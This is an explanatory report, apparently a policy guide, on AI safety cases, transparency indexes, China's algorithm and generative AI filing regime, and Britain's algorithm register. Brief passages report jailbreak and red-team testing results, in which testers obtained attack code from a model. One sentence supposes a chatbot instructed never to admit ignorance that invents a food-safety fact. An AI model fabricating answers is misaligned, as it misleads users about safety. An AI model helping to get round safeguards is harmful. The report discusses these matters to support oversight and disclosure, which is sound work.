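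Safety cases fail most dangerously when the people writing them have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people responsible for it had assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe. AI developers are tempted to make a similar assumption when a launch date is already set, so a reviewer should first check how the developer handled evidence that the system was unsafe.

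### Rewriting a vague sentence

"The model was tested for misuse" could describe a month of attacks by experts or one employee typing rude questions over lunch. A drafter can see what each form adds by rewriting it for an imaginary model. All the numbers in the three versions are illustrative. In a model card, the field might read:

> This model is not suitable for breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission. We tested, only in English, whether it refuses such requests. Determined users can sometimes still get help, so products open to the public need their own filters.

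This gives a business something to act on and admits what the developer did not test, but it contains too little detail for anyone to judge the test. A system card should report the result itself:

> Ten professional security testers each had 40 hours to obtain attack code from the release version, with all filters on. They attempted 300 tasks, each based on a different software flaw, and obtained working code for 6 (2%; 95% confidence interval 0.7% to 4.3%). Before testing, we decided not to release the model if the upper end of that interval reached 5%.

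The sample size matters here. One success in 50 tasks would also be 2%, but the interval would then extend to about 11%, far above the limit. Still, the interval covers only chance variation between tasks and makes no allowance for attackers more inventive than these ten. A safety case has to deal with that openly:

> We claim that people without security training will rarely obtain working attack code from the released model. Our evidence is the test of 300 tasks, along with logs showing that the filters stayed on throughout. If professionals succeed on 2% of tasks in 40 hours, untrained people should succeed no more often. Our weakest assumption is that nobody will publish a trick that untrained people can copy. If a published trick works on more than 5% of the tasks, our claim fails and we will suspend access until we have fixed the filters.

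Published results are often less complete than the second version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the statement doesn't give the number of requests or the refusal rate that OpenAI would have considered too low. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, and readers also need to know how many of those OpenAI's other filters would have stopped.

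### What developers disclose in practice

The newest edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, scores developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies for transparency. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material. Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Each company could then contest its scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last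 with 14.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* bases its headline on the latest fall but cautions that the criteria changed. In 2025, 55 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The mix of companies also changed, and the 2024 rise owed much to a new procedure that invited companies to submit unpublished information. The three averages therefore can't show a trend by themselves.

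Other evidence does suggest that companies became less open. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Some also stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 one.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They did little better on how much people use their models and for what (25%), the computing power used in training (26%) and the models' users and impact (29%). They scored far higher, at 69% each, on release practices and acceptable-use policies, which a company has to tell its customers about anyway.

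On safety, Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader could not tell how much of a high score came from memorized answers. This edition of the index covers models current in May 2025, before California's law and the EU's duties took effect, and later system cards may disclose more about risk. The index also awards points for disclosing information whether or not it is true or reassuring, so a dangerous model with thorough documentation could score 95.

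### Fixed fields or free text

A regulator can require developers to fill in set fields, ideally in a format that software can read, or let them write as they like. Fixed fields make facts easier to find. Wan and colleagues compiled reports on the six companies that had not submitted their own, and also used an AI agent to search the same kinds of public source. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the human experts had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators. The agent also missed information, and weeding out the irrelevant material it returned took expertise. If specialists working for weeks overlook that much, a customer or journalist is unlikely to find it.

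Disclosures are also easier to compare when every developer answers the same questions. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documentation for 28 models from nine developers into trading cards, so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the safety evidence. Outsiders had to do this work because the developers' documents have no common layout. With standard fields, a regulator's software could list every model whose developer had left the sample size blank, or flag a threshold that had changed between versions.

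However, a badly designed field collects useless answers. Earlier editions of the index gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". Under the 2025 edition, developers must name the specific capabilities they worked to improve in the later stages of training. They may also say that they lack a fact, such as the energy used by a rented data centre, if they name the company that has it. Drafters should copy this allowance, since a form that does not accept "unknown" encourages guesswork.

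Some findings do not fit into a form's fields. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets. A form offering only "passed" and "failed" would have forced a misleading answer. Adding "inconclusive" as an option without requiring reasons, however, would make it easy for developers to dismiss bad results.

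A disclosure form should use fields for facts and free text for reasoning. The fields would record which version the developer tested, who ran the test, the sample size, the threshold and the result, with "not tested" and "inconclusive" among the permitted answers. In the free text, the developer would explain why it thinks the results justify release. This explanation would be compulsory whenever a result was inconclusive or crossed a threshold. The fields will go out of date quickly, as the index's 55 new indicators suggest. A legislature should therefore let a regulator revise them without new legislation, as New York's new office could do under its rulemaking power.

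## Filing an algorithm or an AI model in China

China has had a compulsory disclosure form with set fields since 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, administers the form and can refuse incomplete ones. It has extended the filing requirement to new kinds of AI through further rules, without a new statute each time. A company that files receives a number, which it must show its users.

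Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs an app that recommends cooking videos. It later adds a chatbot that answers questions about recipes, and then a companion character called Grandma for lonely users. Each addition subjects the company to more rules.

### Who has to file

The duty to file comes from the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), which took effect on March 1, 2022. The rules cover algorithms that provide information to users by generating content, personalising recommendations, ranking and selecting items, searching and filtering, or dispatching work and making decisions. The last group includes the software that assigns orders to food delivery riders.

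Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file, but the provisions define neither phrase. In ordinary language, the phrases suggest services that can influence what large numbers of people think or get them to act together, such as a news feed or a social network. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese system with a British one, concludes that in practice China applies the duty to all AI services open to the public, including those developed abroad. Even a cooking app would therefore probably have to file. Because the wording is vague, the regulator decides which services are covered, and a company that guesses wrong faces the consequences.

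Two later sets of rules widened the duty. The first, in force since January 10, 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters. It applies to companies that offer such a service to users and to companies that supply the technology behind it. A company can be both, and Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its products for business clients, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The second set, in force since August 15, 2023, covers generative AI and refers back to the 2022 filing procedure.

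### What the form asks

The CAC published a user manual for its filing system in February 2022, and most of what outsiders know about the form comes from the manual's screenshots. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* goes through the screenshots field by field. The company first enters its name, registration number, address, website, business licence and number of monthly active users. It also names the person responsible for the algorithm, provides that person's identity document and proof of employment, and signs a letter of commitment, as Pi and colleagues found.

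The cooking company would next state what its app does, what kind of customer it serves, whether users must register under their real names and whether the app already has any government approval. It would describe each function in fewer than 500 Chinese characters. For each function that relies on an algorithm, it would also list the steps a user takes to reach it, so that an official can find it in the app. Other fields cover the controls for personalisation and the protection of young users.

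In the part on the algorithm, the company enters the algorithm's type, version number, launch date and field of use, and describes it in up to 200 characters. It chooses many of its answers from menus. It also states whether the inputs include biometric or identity information, and describes the algorithm's "strategy", its risks and how they are prevented. The manual contained no screenshots of the pages on strategy and risks, so the exact questions are unknown outside the companies that have answered them. Finally, the company uploads a self-assessment of the algorithm's security and the much shorter text it proposes to make public.

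Sources disagree on whether the company must describe its training data. One screen has fields for the name and a brief description of each open-source or self-built dataset. Sheehan and Du (2022) read these fields as compulsory in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, while Pekingnology read them as optional. Both relied on the manual and neither cites a completed filing, so the question remains open. Filling in the fields is safer, because regulators can reject a filing they consider incomplete. The question matters less for generative models, because a second procedure, described below, covers their training data.

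The form has no field for source code. Sheehan and Du found that the filing duty did not appear to give the government direct access to companies' algorithms, as some people thought it did when the CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022. But Article 28 of the provisions has regulators carry out their own security assessments and requires companies to give them the technical and data support they need. It is unclear how much use officials could make of that support. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which staff from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors and simplified language.

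### Deadlines and penalties

Articles 24 to 26 set the timetable, and every period runs in working days:

1. The company files within 10 days of starting to provide the service.
2. If the materials are complete, the national or provincial regulator accepts the filing within 30 days, issues a number and publishes the entry. If they are incomplete, it tells the company why within the same 30 days.
3. The company displays the number in a clear position on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
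4. If any of the filed information changes, the company updates the filing within 10 days.
5. If the company ends the service, it cancels the filing within 20 days.

Under these articles, the cooking app could recommend videos for two weeks before its owner filed anything, and for another six weeks before the filing number arrived. Under Article 25, a filing only has to be complete to be accepted. An official who thinks the algorithm is harmful has to use other powers, such as the assessments under Article 28, after which regulators can set a deadline for fixing problems.

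The duty to update could become burdensome because the filed details include the version number. On a strict reading, a company that changes its algorithm every week would be filing updates all year. A drafter copying the Chinese timetable should specify which changes require an update.

If a company fails to file, update its entry or display its number, regulators issue a warning or public criticism and order it to comply by a set date. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend the service's information updates and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). Under Article 33, if a company obtains a filing by submitting false materials or hiding relevant facts, regulators cancel the filing and, in serious cases, impose a fine in the same range.

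Fines of that size would not trouble Tencent or ByteDance, but losing access to users would. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores have removed apps that broke the rules and now require a filing number before they list a new one. A company that depends on such a store therefore has to file before launch, although Article 24 allows it to file afterward. Some local governments also pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for not filing.

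### A self-assessment for each type of algorithm

The self-assessment is the longest document in an ordinary filing, and the CAC provides seven templates for it. The templates follow the types of algorithm in the 2022 provisions, except that searching and filtering have separate templates and generative AI has two, one for companies that offer it to users and one for companies that supply it to other businesses. In all seven, the company has to explain how it reduces risks and protects users' rights. The table shows which other subjects each template covers, according to Pi and colleagues.

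| Template | Content governance | Diversity of content | Evaluation of decisions | Model security | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Information retrieval | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Content filtering | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ranking and selection | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scheduling and dispatch | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
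| Generative AI for business clients | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI for users | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The differences mostly make sense. A recommendation feed can narrow what people see, so its template includes questions about diversity. A dispatch system can give delivery riders impossible schedules, so the developer has to evaluate its decisions. The British register that Pi's team studied uses one template for every tool, from a simple set of rules to a large language model, so its questions can't go very deep into any of them.

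Oddly, the template for personalised recommendation has no section on data security, even though the cooking app would use a record of everything each user has watched. China's Personal Information Protection Law covers such data, but an official would learn nothing about it from the self-assessment.

Pi and colleagues describe the review of an ordinary algorithm filing as a procedural check through the online system. An official can confirm that the company has uploaded the right type of self-assessment without knowing whether it is true.

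### The second procedure for generative AI

Because of its chatbot, the cooking company faces a much tougher process. Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers of generative services with the same two undefined properties only to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. But between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing, and they described two parallel procedures. A company usually completes the ordinary algorithm filing first, which is largely a formality. For generative products open to the public, the authorities then require a separate filing of the model.

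Lawyers call this "dual filing", but they don't all divide the filings in the same way. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at Fangda Partners, gives the example of a product with a generative component, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. Its provider would file the search and ranking algorithms with the central CAC and the generative component with the provincial office. The example includes only one filing for the generative component, but the guide also says that generative algorithms are filed with the central CAC, and most entries in the central algorithm register concern generative AI. If the cooking company trains its own chatbot, it should expect to file it twice.

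The filing for the model requires five attachments:

- a longer security self-assessment, covering the data and the model
- the service agreement for the model
- the rules that staff follow when they label training data
- a list of keywords that the product blocks
- a set of questions for testing the model's answers

The company also creates test accounts so that provincial officials can question the model before the public does. If they are unhappy with its behaviour, the company fine-tunes it and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC outsources this testing, but Bit Wise could not find out to which agencies. The company and the regulator seem to stay in contact after launch, much as Chinese social media platforms do with the regulator.

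The timetable in the 2022 provisions includes none of this testing, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the meetings and tests outside the online system. The lawyers gave conflicting accounts of whether companies start the second procedure themselves or wait for the CAC to ask, and of whether provincial offices run their own tests or only pass documents on to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces, and it was changing so fast in 2024 that a company could not rely on another company's experience from three months earlier.

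A national standard that took effect in 2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, has made preparation easier. It requires security controls throughout a model's life, including audits of the training data, monitoring of outputs and management of risks after release. Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. Companies can measure themselves against it before officials log in, but they can't use it to predict how strictly a given office will judge the answers. Pi and colleagues also doubt whether the authorities have the capacity to verify such detailed submissions.

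### Building on a model that someone else has filed

The cooking company can avoid most of this work by not training a model. If its chatbot calls a filed model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another, the company needs only registration (dengji) with the local internet office. Registration is mainly for record-keeping and requires no substantive approval beforehand. It has become the more common route, with 133 products completing registration and 124 completing filing in July and August 2026, according to 界面新闻's *7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

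Registration, the lighter route, is for products that call a filed model directly. A company that first retrains the model on its own data has changed what officials tested, so it should ask the local office whether registration is enough.

Testing the model once and letting many products rely on the result saves a lot of repeated work. But an app can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. The cooking company might instruct its chatbot never to admit ignorance, and the chatbot might then make up a safe storage time for cooked rice. Officials would not have seen this behaviour when they tested the original model, and they are unlikely to discover it through a procedure meant for record-keeping.

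### What officials test for

No official document describes what the testers ask. Everyone in the industry who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that "content security" comes first, and the reason is clear from the rules. Article 1 of the 2022 provisions lists carrying forward the "Socialist core value view" among its aims, before national security and citizens' rights. The CAC's 2022 deep synthesis rules (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*) state the same aim, and the 2023 measures require chatbots' output to reflect core socialist values.

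This aim affects ordinary product decisions, including the choice of supplier. Companies must present information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in pop-up windows and in lists of popular searches, and they must keep prohibited content from spreading, for example with a list of blocked keywords. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC reviews products more cautiously if they depend on foreign software services, partly because those services often lack "positive energy" mechanisms and controls on sensitive content.

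The provisions also have aims that would be familiar in other countries. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. They also require platforms to protect delivery workers' pay and rest. A company's self-assessment may therefore treat both political censorship and consumer protection as security matters.

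Sheehan and Du contrast this with model cards, which outsiders can use to look for bias. In China, the government decides what counts as a risk, and citizens have no part in judging it. Another country could borrow the templates and test accounts without the censorship, but the two easily go together. A regulator that can question every chatbot before launch, and doesn't have to publish what it is looking for, is well placed to control what chatbots tell people about the government.

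### Whether filing amounts to a licence

Two prominent scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the process for generative AI in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie analyst, wrote that regulators had come to treat the process more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model's safety. Comparing the two passages, Bit Wise points out that simple record-keeping would be a light form of regulation, whereas a licence lets the state keep any model offline, for political reasons today and perhaps because of catastrophic risks later.

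The legal text supports Zhang's view. Article 24 allows filing after launch, under Article 25 officials check only whether the materials are complete, and the 2023 measures apply the same articles to generative AI. In practice, officials test generative models before launch and can keep asking for changes, which supports Sheehan's view. The evidence of this practice is limited because it comes from a handful of lawyers in 2024 who sometimes contradicted one another, and because Sheehan commented on a draft of the article that reports it.

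Later sources mostly agree with him, however. Pi and colleagues (2026) classify filing as pre-market approval, although they worked from public documents and could not observe official reviews. Yin and colleagues warn clients that the CAC may take down public AI services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content. Their wording suggests that enforcement is selective and that some smaller services run for a while without filing. They mention that the founder of Alien Chat, a companion service, faces criminal prosecution, but the charge concerns pornographic content that the AI generated, so the case does not show what happens to a company that only fails to file.

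A company that trains its own chatbot for the public should therefore plan as if it needed a licence. Zhang's description better fits the ordinary filing of a recommendation algorithm and the registration of an app that calls a filed model.

Filing is an unusual kind of licence because officials hardly ever have to refuse it. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail. It adjusts the model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing, but that figure is a poor guide to how many the CAC had held back, because research institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have wanted to release them.

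For the company, this can be worse than an open refusal, because it has no decision to contest and no published list of what the testers want. The 30-day limit is little help if officials can always ask for another round of fine-tuning. Bit Wise suggests that some developers may respond by focusing on business clients or launching abroad while they wait. A legislature that wants officials to test models before release should say so in the law and include the criteria, a deadline and a right to written reasons.

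The CAC has acknowledged part of the problem. According to one of the lawyers, the agency was struggling with the number of filings in 2024 and was considering reserving the thorough review for high-risk models. That August, its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce companies' costs.

### The changes of 2026

Grandma would bring the cooking company under the newest rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the exclusions, including customer service, work assistants and answering factual questions. The recipe chatbot would therefore fall outside the rules, but a character who asks users about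 their day and remembers their troubles would be covered.

The company has to assess Grandma's safety and send a report to the provincial internet office before launch. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when new technology changes the service significantly. The report covers the training data, the number of users, their ages, the time they spend on the service, and how the company handles complaints and responds to users in extreme distress. Provincial offices review these reports on paper every year.

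Here the written law requires a step before launch, which the 2022 provisions did not. One of Bit Wise's lawyers had predicted something like this: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The user thresholds are also much clearer than "public opinion properties", because a company can check both numbers on its own dashboard.

The new rules add to the old ones. If the company already has an algorithm filing, Latham & Watkins advises it to consider whether Grandma requires an update to that filing. The company may not offer Grandma to minors, because the rules ban virtual family members and partners for them. App stores must check that such a service has completed its assessment and filing before listing it. The usual fine is again 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 if a violation endangers people's lives and health and causes harm.

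On November 9, 2026, the CAC opened a single online system for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and closed the separate systems for algorithms and blockchain. According to its notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), the change is meant to make filing more standardised and access easier for companies and the public. Anyone can search the site by company, filing name or filing number, according to IT之家's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线，可一体化开展生成式人工智能、算法等备案* (2026).

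The notice mentions no change to the deadlines, the documents or the testing of models, so companies should assume that both procedures for generative AI continue, even though they share an entrance. Commentary about the 2022 manual is no longer a reliable guide to the exact fields, because it describes a system that no longer operates. The new form may settle the disagreement about training data.

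Apple has built the Chinese rules into its app submission process. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports a new page where developers declare whether an app for mainland China offers AI-generated content or has features that need a security assessment. The page covers chatbots, image and video generation, and the editing of voices and faces. A developer that uses another company's technology may also have to upload an authorisation or usage agreement with its filing information. Developers have until January 31, 2027 to supply the information for existing apps, but must supply it for new apps when they submit them. If the cooking company wants its chatbot on iPhones, it will have to finish the paperwork before Apple reviews the app, even though Article 24 would give it until ten working days after launch.

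## Judging what a public register reveals

Once the Hangzhou company has its filing number, anyone who uses the cooking app can follow a link to the published entry, which contains only a small part of what the company submitted. Several other countries also keep official lists of algorithms, and these differ so much that the word "register" tells a reader very little. Five questions bring out most of the differences:

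1. Who has to enter their systems?
2. Does anyone check the entries?
3. How much of the information can the public see?
4. Can people search it, including people who don't yet know what they are looking for?
5. What happens if an entry is missing, false or out of date?

The first and last questions determine what a reader can conclude from finding no entry for a system. If registration is compulsory and skipping it carries a serious penalty, a missing entry suggests that the system is either not in use or in use illegally, but readers can infer almost nothing from a missing entry if registration is voluntary.

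### What China publishes

China requires companies with services open to the public to register their algorithms, so the register reveals little about the software that police or welfare offices use. Officials check ordinary filings for completeness and test generative models. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC publishes each algorithm's name, category and main purpose, along with the company, the product and the filing number. The company also writes a short explanation for the public. In the first batch, in August 2022, this was usually a single page of six brief answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". The regulator keeps the self-assessment and the section on risks, so readers can't learn from the register what the company thinks could go wrong with its algorithm.

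One of the early entries concerns "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social network Weibo. Sheehan and Du report that it describes the ranking roughly as follows:

> score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

An outsider can tell from the multiplication that a topic many people look up can rank below one that fewer people look up but a larger share of them respond to. Suppose a topic scores 300 on the three kinds of popularity combined and has a coefficient of 0.5. Its final score is 150, which puts it below a topic that scores 200 and has a coefficient of 1.

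The public description of Weibo's algorithm contains little beyond a formula. Sheehan and Du think someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could essentially have guessed the description, and they are nearly right. The formula doesn't specify what counts as an interaction or the period over which Weibo measures popularity. A journalist who sees a scandal drop off the list can't tell from the description whether people lost interest or someone at Weibo removed the topic.

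The entry for recommendations on Douyin, ByteDance's video app for China, is much longer. In Pekingnology's translation, the system uses data on the user's device, location and behaviour, including searches, downloads, shares and purchases. A model estimates how likely the user is to interact with a video. The system then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention" and other mechanisms before making a recommendation, and uses the user's reaction to update their profile. Douyin also includes some content from categories the user has seldom watched, plus one item chosen at random, to keep them out of an "information cocoon".

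This entry is more useful. Some users will not have known that their location and purchases affect what they see, and the 2022 provisions allow them to opt out of personalised recommendations. They can also learn that the model predicts whether they will interact with a video rather than whether they will be glad they watched it. A researcher could test the promise of variety by opening a new account, watching only cat videos and counting how often something else appears. But the entry doesn't specify the proportion of unfamiliar content, so a very small amount would fulfil the promise.

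Douyin does not explain the word "intervention" in its entry. It could mean breaking up a run of similar videos, promoting official news or suppressing a subject. Article 12 of the provisions encourages companies to use "content de-weighting" and "scattering interventions", so Douyin may have borrowed the regulator's vocabulary. Neither company's description includes a test result or a known failure.

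### Counting the entries

China publishes a separate list for each procedure, and journalists easily confuse the totals. The algorithm figures below come from Pi and colleagues, and the generative AI figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Procedure | One entry stands for | Total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | An algorithm | 5,822, from 3,787 entities | November 2025 |
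| Generative AI filing | A generative AI service | 1,245 | October 31, 2026 |
| Generative AI registration | An app or function that calls a filed model | 955 | October 31, 2026 |

Adding these totals would count some products twice, because a company that trains its own chatbot usually files both the algorithm and the service. Even the generative entries on the algorithm list, which made up about 87% of it (roughly 5,100 entries), measure something different from the second row. By the end of 2025, only 748 generative services had completed their own filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Counting the 5,100 entries as models that officials had tested would overstate the number almost sevenfold.

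Between the end of 2025 and October 2026, the number of filed services grew by two thirds, and the number of registered apps more than doubled from 435. The CAC's notice for September and October lists changed information for only one filed service, although more than 1,100 services had filed before September and companies have ten working days to report changes. AI companies revise their models far more often than that figure suggests. Perhaps the notice covers only changes to published facts, such as a product's name. If it covers all changes, either many companies are not reporting them or officials don't regard a revised model as a change. In each case, a reader can't assume that an entry describes the version now in use.

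The same notice also requires an app that uses generative AI to display the model's name and filing number, or the number the app received on registration, in a prominent place or on its product page. This is more helpful to users, because someone who gets dangerous advice from a cooking chatbot can find out whose model produced it.

### Whether officials could understand the filings

Officials receive far more information than the public does, but there is little evidence of how well they understand it. The account of ByteDance staff resorting to metaphors at the CAC is second-hand and concerns one meeting, and most engineers would probably use metaphors to explain a recommendation system to people outside the field. Pi and colleagues' doubts about officials' capacity to verify the filings aren't based on direct observation either. Filings that officials had rejected on technical grounds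 would be better evidence, but the CAC doesn't publish those.

For some purposes, officials don't need to understand how an algorithm works. They can test a chatbot by asking it questions and reading the answers. A recommendation feed is harder to judge this way, because each user sees something different and the effects may build up over months.

Sheehan and Du defend even a register that officials only half understand. Before it existed, they argue, officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and a skeletal account of the main algorithms shows them where to demand more. They compare the register to China's early internet controls, which looked clumsy and which many people called futile, until the government learned enough to tighten them. The comparison is persuasive about how the state gains capacity, but it is no reason to expect that citizens will learn more too.

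### Finding an entry, or failing to

Pi and colleagues found that nobody could search the Chinese register online. The CAC released each batch of entries as a Word document, and anyone who wanted to analyse them had to download the files and combine them by hand. This finding is now partly out of date, because a searchable system opened in November 2026 and anyone can check whether a particular app has filed. A researcher who wants to compare every algorithm that assigns work to delivery riders still needs something like a filter by type or a single file of all the entries. IT之家 mentions neither in its report on the new system. Search also doesn't add any detail to an entry as thin as Weibo's.

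It is unclear how often the authorities punish missing or false filings. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, they dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to a July digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That total does not separate products that lacked a filing from those that broke other rules, such as rules on illegal content.

### The push for fuller disclosure

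From late 2024 the Chinese authorities pressed large platforms to tell the public more than their register entries did. In November they began a three-month campaign against filter bubbles, in which people see only content that matches their views, and against charging different groups of customers different prices. The Communist Party's cyberspace commission led the campaign with the industry ministry and other agencies, according to TechNode. Douyin had already described its remedy for filter bubbles in its 2022 entry, but the authorities evidently did not think such statements were enough.

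Douyin responded in January 2025 by promising ten measures to increase transparency, while one of its vice presidents, Li Liang, denied that its recommendations contributed to filter bubbles. In March it opened a website about its algorithm and its moderation of content. The site describes two kinds of model:

- A two-tower model has one neural network that converts information about a user into a string of numbers and another that does the same for each video. The more closely the two strings match, the likelier Douyin is to recommend the video.
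- A Wide & Deep model combines two ways of learning. The "wide" part memorises which features have occurred together in the past, while the "deep" part generalises to combinations that are rare or new.

Readers of the site can understand how Douyin recommends videos that nobody has labelled as suitable for them. The algorithm finds correlations between behaviour and the features of content "rather than understanding the content itself", according to a passage Feng quotes in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*. On the site, Douyin also denies that the app spies on its users, but accepts that people may feel watched when they search for pet food in one app and then see advertisements for it in another.

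This is a better explanation than the 2022 entry, and Douyin's more than 600 million daily users had good reason to want one. But it can't settle the dispute about filter bubbles, in which Douyin has an obvious interest. That would require measurements, preferably by someone outside the company, of things such as how the range of subjects in people's feeds changes over their first six months on the app. Neither TechNode nor Feng mentions the site publishing any such figures.

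In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered the major platforms it supervises to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. The first six were Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and Didi, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). The regulator collected the statements on its WeChat account, which at least made them easier to compare. The required subjects are close to the headings in the 2022 register entries, which suggests that the register had not explained the algorithms well enough.

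By May 2026 the emphasis had moved from describing algorithms to changing them. The CAC announced that 14 platforms for everyday services, including food delivery, shopping and travel, had made 63 improvements and 139 commitments, TechNode reported. The travel site Qunar set up a task force to make prices more transparent and to stop its algorithms from charging repeat customers more. Meituan announced 13 measures on order allocation, overtime rules for riders, and consultation with riders, academics and the public.

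These commitments could matter more to a delivery rider than any explanation of a neural network. But the totals only show how much the companies promised. To check whether Meituan kept its commitments, riders would need each one in writing with a deadline. They would also need figures from before and after, such as how long riders work and how often they have to rush to meet a delivery time. A register could include all of this alongside the algorithm's entry.

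### Britain's register of government algorithms

The British register covers public bodies, which the Chinese one largely leaves out. It operates under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. The government introduced it as a voluntary scheme in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Pi and colleagues' findings on its design answer the five questions very differently from the Chinese rules:

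| Question | China | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Companies with services open to the public | Central government departments and certain other public bodies |
| Who checks | Officials, for completeness; they also test generative models | The organisation itself |
| What the public sees | Basic facts and a short explanation | A summary and a fuller record of how the tool works, its purpose and its impact |
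| How people can search | By company, filing name or filing number | By organisation, function, technical capability, stage of use, region or date |
| Penalty for a missing entry | Warnings and fines, and exclusion from some app stores | None |
| Time limit for updates | Ten working days | None |

The ATRS covers tools that either significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. About a tenth of the entries are for simple systems that sort cases by fixed rules. No statute backs the ATRS requirement, but a senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping its records accurate.

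The register listed fewer than ten tools in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. Comparing that total with China's 5,822 would make little sense because the register covers government, while China's list mainly covers business. Nobody can tell whether the register is nearly complete or missing most tools without a separate count of the tools that departments use, perhaps from their purchasing records.

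Pi and colleagues examined the entry for DARAT, a tool that two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, designed to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The forces published the entry in 2022, before putting the tool into use. It lists the data sources and 46 risk factors, so an expert on domestic abuse could notice that an important factor was missing or that a questionable one had been included. Weibo's entry doesn't allow a comparable check.

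In the DARAT entry, the police also promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added one or updated the entry, and readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold. The police may not have broken their promise, since they had not deployed the tool. But readers could learn about DARAT in detail from the entry without finding out whether the police were using it.

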